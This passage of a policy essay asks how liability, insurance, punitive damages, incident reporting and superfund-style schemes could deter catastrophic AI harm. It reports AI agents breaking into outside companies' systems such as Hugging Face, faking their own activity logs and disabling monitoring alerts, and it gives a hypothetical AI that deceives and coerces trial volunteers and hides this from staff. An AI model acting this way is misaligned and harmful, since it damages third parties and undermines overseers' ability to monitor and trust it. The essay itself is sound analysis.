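OpenAI could easily pay to rebuild 2,000 servers. The threat of a bill works less well when the harm costs more than the company is worth, and it doesn't work at all if nobody survives to send the bill. Supporters of strict liability for AI often have such disasters in mind. Three situations need separate treatment:

- The harm is irreversible, but the firm can pay for it, as with a single death.
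- The harm costs more than the firm can pay.
- The harm leaves no working court or no claimant, as human extinction would.

Pollution law can deter irreversible harm because a firm's reason to prevent a spill depends on how much it would have to pay, whether or not the money repairs anything. If a spill killed every fish of a species that lived in only one river, government trustees could still claim damages, perhaps the cost of protecting a similar river. Liability can also deter deaths that chatbots help to cause, although the awards may be too low. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess regulations. Weil told Filan that tort awards tend to be lower, largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. This gap is a reason to raise the awards rather than give up on liability.

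Polluters have also run out of money. In July 2013 an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The railway had C$25 million of liability insurance and sought bankruptcy protection the next month. The victims and other creditors eventually shared more than C$400 million, but most of it came from other companies connected with the oil or the shipment.

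Pollution law has no remedy for a harm that destroys the legal system, and it has never needed one, because governments and courts survive even the worst spills. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Many people would dispute that, but if it is true, ordinary damages do not account for most of the risk.

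### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as though it cost $30,000, and so may take too little care or do something too dangerous to be worthwhile. Voluntary insurance does little to solve this. About 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards losses the person would never have had to pay, so many people will sensibly not buy it.

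In Ramakrishnan's AI version, a developer with assets of $5 billion has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can cut that risk to 1 percent with a basic safety regime for $10 million, to 0.5 percent with an advanced one for $50 million, or to 0.1 percent with a comprehensive one for $200 million. The table shows the results under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Cost of regime | Risk left | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's expected loss | Total cost to firm |
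|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 400 | 5 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the firm is better off with the basic one. Moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. It reduces the firm's expected liability by only $20 million, because the firm can never lose more than the $5 billion it has.

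The firm would choose differently if it had more money to lose. The advanced regime costs $40 million more than the basic one and cuts the risk by half a percentage point, so it is worth buying once the firm stands to lose more than $8 billion ($40 million ÷ 0.005). The comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and cuts the risk by a further 0.4 percentage points, so it is worth buying once the firm stands to lose more than $37.5 billion. That is less than a fifth of the harm, so liability can give a firm the right incentive even if the firm couldn't pay for the whole disaster.

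These thresholds assume that the firm cares only about expected profit, knows the risks, and expects a court to trace the harm to it. They also assume that the firm's precautions reduce its expected loss. That is true of the firm's own assets, because a safer firm is less likely to lose them, but it is true of an insurance premium only if the insurer charges safer firms less. The figures are invented, and nobody knows whether spending $200 million would cut the risk of an AI disaster by a factor of twenty.

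### Would negligence work better?

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a firm near insolvency a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a disaster would ruin the firm however careful it had been, whereas under negligence it might owe nothing if it could persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. Its lawyers can therefore tell executives that better testing offers some protection against ruin.

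The three safety regimes support this argument only in part. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the firm could spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, whereas the basic regime costs a total of $60 million. The firm would therefore choose the advanced regime under negligence but the basic one under strict liability.

But a court that weighed the costs against the harm would require the comprehensive regime. The firm would then have to spend $200 million to avoid a total cost of $60 million, so it would choose to be negligent. It would comply only if it had more than $30 billion at stake, which is not much less than the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability. Shavell proves that firms with few enough assets ignore a negligence rule too, though they start taking proper care at a lower level of assets than under strict liability.

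Juries are also unpredictable. If a court would certainly condemn the basic regime, the firm gains from choosing the advanced one only if it thinks the court is at least 60 percent likely to excuse that choice.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) disputes the usual ranking of strict liability and negligence. Shavell's model treats care as effort, but MacMinn finds that if care costs money instead, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence. A plausible reason is that victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on safety, so safety is slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt. In Ramakrishnan's example, this saves the firm about $250,000 on the advanced regime, far too little to change its choice.

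Either rule can also make a company more reckless after a disaster. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer awaiting a ruinous judgment may gamble on a risky new product, because only a huge success could save it. He suggests that legislatures consider, among other remedies, making officers and directors personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe without having hired independent experts to investigate such risks. This would put liability on the people who make the decisions, though most of them would be unable to pay the damages too.

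Compulsory financial assurance addresses the insolvency argument more directly. Suppose the law required the $5 billion developer to insure itself for $40 billion and capped its liability at that amount. If the premium equalled the insurer's expected payout, it would be $400 million with the basic regime, $200 million with the advanced one and $40 million with the comprehensive one. Adding the cost of each regime brings the totals to $410 million, $250 million and $240 million, so the developer would narrowly favour the comprehensive regime.

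If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, insurance would be worse than none, because the developer would have nothing of its own at stake and could save $10 million by dropping even the basic regime. Shavell shows that compulsory full insurance leads to the right level of care if insurers can observe that care, and to no care if they can't. An insurer can check that a power company has installed a safety device, for example, but may not know how well the company trains its staff. Similarly, an AI insurer could check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests will continue to do so.

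Compulsory insurance and minimum-asset rules can also keep out small firms whose work would be worth the risk, as Shavell (2005) describes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. For AI, that might mean leaving the most advanced models to a few very rich companies.

### What a trillion-dollar company has to lose

The leading developers are now worth far more than $5 billion. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Its value would have to fall by almost 98 percent before it had less than $37.5 billion at stake.

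But a company's market value reflects the profits that investors expect, not the cash it holds, and a catastrophe could wipe out those expectations within days. Customers might leave, and governments might order the company to switch off its models. A company worth $1.75 trillion before the catastrophe might have much less to pay victims by the time they won in court.

That is bad for the victims, but it need not weaken the deterrent. Shareholders lose the same amount whether the value goes to victims or disappears. A company that expects a $200 billion disaster to destroy it has a good reason to pay for the comprehensive regime under any liability rule, or none. The judgment-proof problem is therefore most serious for smaller developers, and for projects that a large company runs through a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts make the parent pay.

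Even the largest companies can't pay for the worst disasters. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer can choose between releasing a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. A strictly liable developer worth $1.75 trillion would expect to lose $10 billion from the safer release and $17.5 billion from the riskier one. It would choose the riskier release if doing so added more than $7.5 billion in profit, even though it would also add $40 billion in expected harm. If either disaster halved the company's value before anyone could collect, victims could recover at most $875 billion in both cases, so liability would give the company no reason to prefer the safer release.

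### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil would use punitive damages to charge for unpayable harm earlier, when a smaller accident shows that something much worse could have happened. A court adds these damages to the compensation for the plaintiff's own loss.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the staff. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, so compensation comes to $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 plaintiffs, so each receives another $20 million.

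Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm too large to compensate, $2 billion in the example. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. The elasticity *E*ₚ measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10 percent. *E*ₐ is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

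Suppose the system's deception caused half of the 100 injuries, with an elasticity of 1, and an ordinary dosing mistake caused the other half, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. Each victim of the deception would receive about $33 million in punitive damages, and each victim of the dosing mistake about $7 million. The total would still be $2 billion, but more of it would be for the failure more closely linked to a possible catastrophe.

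Weil suggests estimating *N* from tests of the model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate whether the model could take it, how likely it would be to do so, and how much harm would follow. The total across routes is a minimum, because the evaluators may have missed some. The estimate has to reflect what a reasonable developer would have believed when it trained or deployed the system, so the jury may not raise it just because something later went wrong.

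The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard this would be. OpenAI's experts could say that the agents broke in only to get the answers to a test. Hugging Face's experts could reply that OpenAI had no way of knowing beforehand that their goal would be so limited. If the jury put the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe at 0.2 percent, the punitive damages would be $2 billion. If it chose 0.02 percent, they would be $200 million. The jury would have no record of past catastrophes to help it judge which estimate was closer.

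Weil told Filan that juries don't need to estimate risks precisely, as long as they aren't consistently biased, because companies respond to what they expect to pay and errors in both directions would roughly cancel out. Weil also argues that regulators have to estimate the same risks before anyone has seen the system fail. That comparison is fair, but it is hard to see how anyone could check that juries were unbiased about events that have never happened. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects the estimates to be so erratic that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

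The law is a bigger obstacle. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which strict liability plaintiffs could rarely prove. The Constitution also limits the amount. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in Weil's example would be 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's proposal would charge the defendant for harm that people outside the case could have suffered but did not.

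After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages. An appeals court halved that, and in 2008 the Supreme Court cut it to about $500 million, roughly the same as the compensation. The Court based its decision on maritime law, not the Constitution, but the decision suggests that the justices might reject punitive damages of 200 times compensation.

Weil doesn't expect courts to make the change on their own. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, and he thinks a statute that warned companies in advance might address some of the constitutional concerns. Such a statute still might not satisfy *Philip Morris*.

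Companies might also prevent the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe without reducing the risk of one. A developer could train its system never to deceive volunteers in a clinical trial without changing whatever made it willing to deceive people. The formula offers some protection, because a company that prevents only half the small accidents this way still owes the same total punitive damages. But if it prevents all of them, there is no plaintiff and it owes nothing. Weil acknowledges this problem, and also accepts that his proposal works badly if companies don't expect near misses.

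The less likely a near miss is, the larger the award for it must be to make the developer face the whole risk, and eventually the award too is more than the company can pay. Suppose the clinical-trial system had a one in ten chance of failing in a way that anyone noticed. When the developer was deciding whether to deploy it, a $2 billion award would add only $200 million to the expected cost. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected cost to reflect the whole risk.

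### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a different approach, based on liability for nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced AI models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable for these events, and its liability would be capped, but it would have to carry insurance.

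Making only the developer liable, which nuclear lawyers call channelling, reduces lawsuits and spares insurers from covering the same accident through several companies. The cap on liability keeps premiums affordable. Trout argues that a company's liability is already limited in practice by what it can pay, so a cap well above that amount, backed by insurance, puts more money at stake. Trout thinks raising the cap beyond about $200 billion would probably lead developers to scale back their activity rather than take more care. Compulsory insurance would also restrain the companies that most underestimate the danger, which may otherwise move fastest.

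Trout expects insurers to help prevent harm as well as cover it. They would probably have to pool their money to cover such large risks, as American nuclear insurers do. A pool has no competitors who could free-ride on its safety research or attract its customers with laxer rules. The nuclear pool sends engineers to inspect plants, and the industry's own safety institute once used its influence to get a utility's senior executives fired.

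The Price-Anderson Act, the American scheme for nuclear accidents, provides compensation in three layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes them as about $500 million from ordinary insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively, and government money after that. It proposes a similar structure for AI catastrophes and suggests that the government could demand security measures or contributions in return for its promise to pay.

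Weil objects that a cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses, which are the ones he most wants developers to prevent. He thinks the arrangement made more sense for nuclear power because regulators knew how to make reactors safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Tran similarly worries that government-funded compensation would let companies keep the profits while taxpayers cover the losses.

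A $200 billion cap with risk-based premiums would greatly change the incentives of a developer with $5 billion. But a developer that risked $5 trillion of harm would have no financial reason to care about harm beyond the first $200 billion. Such a cap is therefore useful for harms that are very large but still insurable, but not for much larger ones.

### What will insurers cover?

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) starts from the standard tests of insurability, which include whether losses happen at random, how large the worst loss could be, whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does, and whether some premium is acceptable to both.

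Harm from advanced AI is hard to insure. An insurer with a million customers can predict roughly how many fire claims it will get because houses mostly burn down one at a time, but a flaw in one popular AI model could affect thousands of customers on the same day. The developer also knows far more than the insurer about how its model behaves, and the insurer has no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

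Insurers cover some AI risks, particularly smaller ones such as the failure of a particular product, but have been wary of large ones. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter thought the true figure was much lower. The next month it reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. The market may have changed since, but $300 million is less than 4 percent of the $8 billion that would make the advanced safety regime worthwhile.

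The limit for insurance in general is higher. Weil told Filan in 2024 that, as he understood it, the largest policies covered about $10 billion. If the price of a $10 billion policy depended on the developer's precautions, the advanced regime would be financially worthwhile for the developer, but the comprehensive one would not. Weil would start with a low estimate of how much harm is insurable and raise it when a company proved that it could buy more cover. Ordinary compensation would apply to harm below that amount, and punitive damages for near misses would address the risk of harm above it.

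A developer that couldn't find an insurer, or enough capital to insure itself, would not be allowed to deploy its system. Weil regards this as a benefit because it gives the insurer, a more cautious company, a say in whether to deploy. It would also give insurers a great deal of power, and they might refuse to cover a fairly safe model because they couldn't price the risk.

### When nobody is left to sue

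No court could award damages after human extinction, so a financial penalty for risking it has to come beforehand. The people who run AI companies would die too, which gives them some reason for caution, but much less than if they weighed the loss to everyone. Weil gave Filan the example of a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The company may well consider that a good bet even though it is bad for the world.

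Under Weil's formula, a company that took a one in a million risk of extinction would owe a millionth of the value of everything lost, spread across the related near misses. At $10 million a life, the lives of the eight billion people now alive are worth $80,000 trillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion, without counting future generations. Anthropic could perhaps pay that. But at a risk above about one in 46,000, the award would exceed the $1.75 trillion Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. Near-miss damages can therefore deter tiny risks of extinction, but if the risk is as high as many of the people most worried about AI believe, the company would again be judgment-proof.

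The government can't solve this by promising to pay because, as Trout notes, it would be judgment-proof too. Trout would instead charge developers a fee before each large training run, based on the estimated risk of disaster, and recommends spending the money on work such as safety research. The fee would not depend on a lawsuit, a near miss or a survivor, and Trout accepts that it can be seen as a tax.

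The fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honesty, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which respondents give their own estimate and predict what others will say. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most others to answer honestly does best by answering honestly too. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Trout also calls for more testing of the method. But the method can't reward experts for being right about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, only for reporting what they believe.

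A fee that matched the risk could also be enormous. For a single training run with a one in a million risk of extinction, the developer would owe the same $80 billion, about as much as Anthropic raised in its record share sale. Few companies would pay that, so the fee would work much like a ban. If officials set a lower fee so that training could continue, developers would again be taking a risk they hadn't fully paid for.

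Weil wants developers to be as cautious as if they owned the world and stood to lose all of it. He accepts that other policies may be necessary for dangers unlikely to produce a near miss. Ramakrishnan, who disagrees with him about strict liability, concludes that developers must have a legal duty to investigate and reduce such risks in advance, and that independent experts or officials must have the power to check that they do.

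## Which features of the pollution regimes still work for AI?

Pollution law combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and other rules, and a legislature could borrow those other rules separately. For example, it could require developers to report every break-in by their AI agents while leaving victims to prove negligence. Each rule relies on some fact about pollution, and the table shows how far that fact holds for AI.

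| Feature | Fact it depends on | Does that hold for AI? | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | Serious risk remains despite reasonable care, and whoever pays had control of the source | Yes for agents in a developer's own tests, much less when a customer chooses the harm | Break-ins by escaped agents, perhaps plain malfunctions |
| Joint and several liability | Several parties contributed to one loss, and whoever pays can recover from the rest | Often between companies, rarely between a company and a criminal | Harm to which both developer and deployer contributed |
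| Retroactive reach | Harm appears long after the conduct, and those who profited can still pay for a remedy | Partly, though most known AI incidents came to light within months | Late harm from models the developer still runs |
| Recovery of response costs | Somebody can say what the cleanup involves and when it is finished | Yes for computer networks, no for published weights or false content | Breached systems and stolen credentials |
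| Compulsory reporting | The person in charge can detect a release, and others can act on the warning | Yes for closed models, if the company monitors them | Break-ins and stolen weights |
| Financial assurance | An insurer can price the risk and cover the loss | Yes for moderate losses, no for the largest | Insurable harm, especially from smaller developers |
| A fund paid for by industry | A quantity that officials can count and that rises with the harm | No, though a tax could still fill the fund | Losses with no identifiable or solvent defendant |

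Nearly every rule in the table works for a break-in by an AI agent, because a company controlled the agent and the victim can add up the cost of recovering. Almost none work for published model weights, because nobody can recall the copies and the government could already find online anything it would learn from a report of the release.

### What a company has to report

Under the Superfund law, the person in charge of a site must notify the National Response Center, a federal office that takes calls day and night, as soon as they know that a reportable quantity of a hazardous substance has escaped. They must call even if nobody has established that the release hurt anyone. Failing to call is a crime that can bring three years in prison. The center passes the report to other agencies and to the governor of any affected state. The site's owner or operator must also publish a notice in local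 newspapers for people the release may have hurt.

Laws in California, New York and the European Union also require reports from developers of advanced AI.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Did it cover the July 2026 break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | No, according to the state |
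| New York's RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours | No, because it takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Without undue delay | Doubtful |

The EU's voluntary code of practice supplies the deadlines, giving developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The July break-in fits the second category fairly well. But the Act covers models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI never planned to sell the research model that was mainly responsible.

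*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the American definition of an incident, which Illinois's SB 315 shares. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

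It is less clear than the state's answer suggests whether OpenAI's agents met that definition. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every available means to solve their task. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a later investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue. OpenAI had also designed the test to measure hacking, so the exclusion for evaluations may be narrower than KQED reported. The hardest element to show is the increased risk of catastrophe, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

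*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes a hack that it calls the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish by themselves. Yet a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A reporting law that doesn't cover such an event is too narrow.

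Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception, or raised the risk of a catastrophe, until they have the details a report would give them. The Superfund law avoids this problem by requiring a report once a set number of pounds has been released. An AI law could require one for any unauthorised entry into somebody else's system. That would include minor incidents, such as the visit to the Australian portal, but a short report takes little work, so a reporting rule can safely cover more than a liability rule. Arnold and Llerena would use narrow definitions only for reports that take more work.

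A shorter deadline would not have helped in July. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it linked the incident to Hugging Face, sooner than any of the AI laws would have required. Most of the delay came earlier, while the agents were active and OpenAI didn't know whose systems they had entered. The incidents in May are a better argument for a legal duty, because months passed before the public heard about them. Mission Local mentions one in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, which SB 53 did not cover either.

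It also matters who receives the report. KQED notes that telling the California emergency office doesn't inform the public. It doesn't inform the victim either, who may not have noticed the break-in. A version of the Superfund law's newspaper notice is therefore worth copying, although an email to the owner of the breached system would work better.

### Would a reporting duty make companies look?

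Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He considers this especially disturbing for AI because society has to rely on developers to discover, understand and reduce those risks. If a chemical company avoids testing its groundwater, the state can still drill a well next door, but officials can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access.

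California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives other developers a reason to be cautious about what they disclose, because it can be cited against them in court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. The complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

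The state's complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The company says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the dispute, but both accounts are compatible with Ramakrishnan's warning, because a company can publish a good deal and still withhold the most damaging information.

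Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted the outside investigators, the research groups METR and Redwood Research, to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, which are among the questions that would matter most in a negligence case.

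A duty to report known incidents requires developers to disclose what they find, but strict liability still gives them a reason not to look. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its old test logs record a break-in nobody has noticed. The victim's losses would be $20 million, and there is a 10 percent chance that the victim would discover the break-in and trace it to the developer without a report. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $6 million if it searches the logs and reports what it finds, and $600,000 if it never looks. The reporting duty doesn't change these figures, because a developer that hasn't looked has nothing to report. Under a negligence rule, the developer might win in court, which would narrow the gap but not close it.

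Even with the duty, a developer that found the break-in might not report it. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for each violation. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, a developer that kept quiet would expect to pay $2.1 million (10 percent of the $20 million liability plus the $1 million penalty), compared with $20 million if it reported. The penalty would have to exceed $180 million before reporting became cheaper. If inspections raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, any penalty above $20 million would be enough. Companies also worry about their reputations, and employees talk, so the calculation understates the reasons some of them have to report. But when liability is large, a small fine for silence does little to encourage reporting.

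A law could make developers look for risks by requiring them to monitor their agents, keep the logs and let outsiders inspect both. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments reveal, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company gains by doing them badly or skipping them. At a Senate hearing in September, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, recommended that developers preserve their agents' written reasoning so that others can track what the agents did. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) also describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which the Department of Energy would set up a programme to test advanced AI. Its tests would find some risks whether or not developers wanted to know about them.

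The Superfund law offers another partial answer. Prosecutors can't use a release report, or anything they learn by following it up, in a criminal case against the person who made it, except to prosecute them for lying. That person still owes the cost of the cleanup. An AI law could copy this and go slightly further, perhaps by barring punitive damages for incidents that the developer reported promptly. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. That might encourage candour about failures that hurt nobody, but it would be a mistake when someone is hurt, because the victim needs the developer's name to sue.

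### Frazier's AI Superfund

Reports don't help a victim whose attacker nobody can identify. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes making large AI companies pay for widespread harm without tracing each incident. The proposal is modeled on Vermont's Climate Superfund Act of 2024 rather than the federal Superfund law. Vermont's act applies to fossil-fuel companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about three decades. The state adds up what climate change has cost it, charges each company in proportion to its emissions, and spends the money on repairs and preparation. It doesn't have to show, for example, whose carbon dioxide caused the flood of July 2023, when two days of rain put much of Vermont under water.

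New York passed a similar law in December 2024, which aims to raise $75 billion over 25 years. Frazier expected long court battles, and the first lawsuit came that same month, when the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute sued over Vermont's law. West Virginia and 21 other states sued New York in February 2025, and the US Justice Department sued both states that May. The challengers argue that federal law, particularly the Clean Air Act, bars states from charging companies for emissions worldwide. Frazier also foresaw the argument that the laws unfairly punish conduct that was legal at the time.

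An AI version of Vermont's fund would face some of the same objections. It would have less federal law to conflict with than Vermont's does, because the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. That could change, since a bipartisan draft bill from June would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The complaint about charging for worldwide activity would apply fully if a state based its charges on a developer's global use or revenue.

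Frazier gives cyberattacks and unemployment as examples of harms the fund might cover. After a rise in cyberattacks, the developers of the models involved would repay part of what the public spent on recovery. For unemployment, the companies that replaced workers with AI would help to pay. He thinks dividing the bill may be easier than people expect because a few companies dominate the market. He counts 45 foundation models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, some with more than 100 million monthly users.

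Concentration helps an official identify whom to charge, but not how much each company should pay. Vermont can base each company's share on tonnes of carbon dioxide because a tonne has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. The law also counts fuel that customers burned, which seems fair because burning fuel always releases the gas. Using an AI model, however, usually harms nobody, and two developers with a million users each could cause very different amounts of harm, depending on their safeguards and on what their users want.

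Suppose a state spends $100 million recovering from cyberattacks that involved two developers' models. Developer A sells access to a closed model, and developer B publishes its model's weights. A accounts for 70 percent of the computing power used in training, 90 percent of the revenue and 80 percent of recorded use. But the attackers preferred B's model because they could remove its safeguards, and they used it in 60 percent of the attacks. B would pay $30 million if the state divided the bill by computing power, $10 million by revenue and $20 million by use, but $60 million by share of the attacks.

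All three measures have further weaknesses. The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger, since removing its safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. Revenue excludes free models, such as the Qwen models that Airbnb uses without paying Alibaba. Officials could get usage figures for a hosted model from its provider, but the developer of an open-weight model can count only downloads, and a downloaded copy might be used by nobody or by a whole company.

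A count of attacks would be the closest equivalent to tonnes emitted. Officials could compile one over several years from incident reports and investigations, then charge higher rates to developers with worse records, much as insurers charge more to employers whose workers often get hurt. But that would give developers another reason not to report attacks, and the count would still include attacks that would have happened without AI. Frazier himself calls it a big assumption that investigators could trace a meaningful share of attacks to advances in AI.

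Unemployment is a worse fit. Frazier thinks economists could work out how much of it AI caused, but the state would also need to know how much each company caused. A company that replaced half its staff might otherwise have gone bankrupt and dismissed everyone, or its lower prices might have created jobs elsewhere. The case for taxing AI to pay for retraining is respectable, but it doesn't depend on treating a lawful decision to adopt new software as pollution.

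The fund makes more sense as a backstop for victims who can't find a defendant, or whose defendant can't pay. That was one purpose of the original Superfund, which was funded partly by a tax on each barrel of oil, regardless of how much harm that barrel had done. The American compensation programme for vaccine injuries also uses a flat tax, usually 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. A small charge on AI revenue or computing could work the same way, though it would give developers no reason to be safer.

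Such a fund could have paid for Hugging Face's rebuilding straight away, before the company knew whose agent had broken in, and then recovered the money from OpenAI a week later. If nobody had ever identified the developer, the industry would have borne the loss.

The weak point of a fund financed by industry taxes is political. Congress let the Superfund taxes expire at the end of 1995 and brought them back only in 2022 and 2023. In the meantime the fund's balance shrank, and general taxpayers covered a growing share of the cost. An AI fund would be vulnerable in the same way, particularly if the companies paying for it lobbied effectively.

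### Should liability reach back?

Retroactive liability was useful at waste sites because the damage appeared years after the dumping. Some AI harm could also appear late. For example, an agent might write a security flaw into hospital software in 2026 that nobody exploits until 2031. Stolen credentials can also go unused for a long time.

The constitutional obstacles to retroactive liability are probably manageable. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not apply a new liability to past conduct unless Congress has clearly told them to. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it struck down a 1992 law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care even though it had left the coal business in 1965. AI companies would have a weaker complaint, since their conduct is recent and several have publicly warned that their products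 could be dangerous.

The value of retroactive liability depends on what the developer can still change. It can't prevent the July break-in, though it could help Hugging Face recover its costs. It would also penalise developers that looked for old incidents. Anthropic found three by searching its own test runs, and a new law that made it liable for them would discourage other companies from searching.

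The argument is much better for a model that a developer trained before the law but still hosts. The developer can test the model again, restrict it or switch it off, and liability for future harm gives it a reason to. Many lawyers wouldn't call this liability retroactive, because the developer chooses each day to keep the model running.

Weights that a developer published before the law took effect are the hardest case. OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, and making it pay for everything people do with old copies would not make those copies safer. The chemical companies at Bluff Road couldn't undo their dumping either, but their money paid a contractor to remove most of the drums. Money from an open-weight developer could compensate victims or help defenders fix flaws. But making that developer pay could also deter others from publishing useful models, if they expected Congress to change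 the rules afterwards.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would cover all three situations. According to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, it would apply to any liability suit filed after enactment, regardless of when the harm or the conduct occurred.

A milder rule would change the time limit for suing when harm is discovered late. In 1986 Congress amended the Superfund law so that, for injuries from hazardous substances, a state's time limit doesn't start until the victim knows, or reasonably should know, what caused the injury. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, has drafted a model strict liability bill that would similarly give victims six years from discovering an injury to sue. That would protect a hospital that discovered the flaw in its software in 2031, without making any developer pay for conduct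 before the law.

### What American lawmakers are proposing

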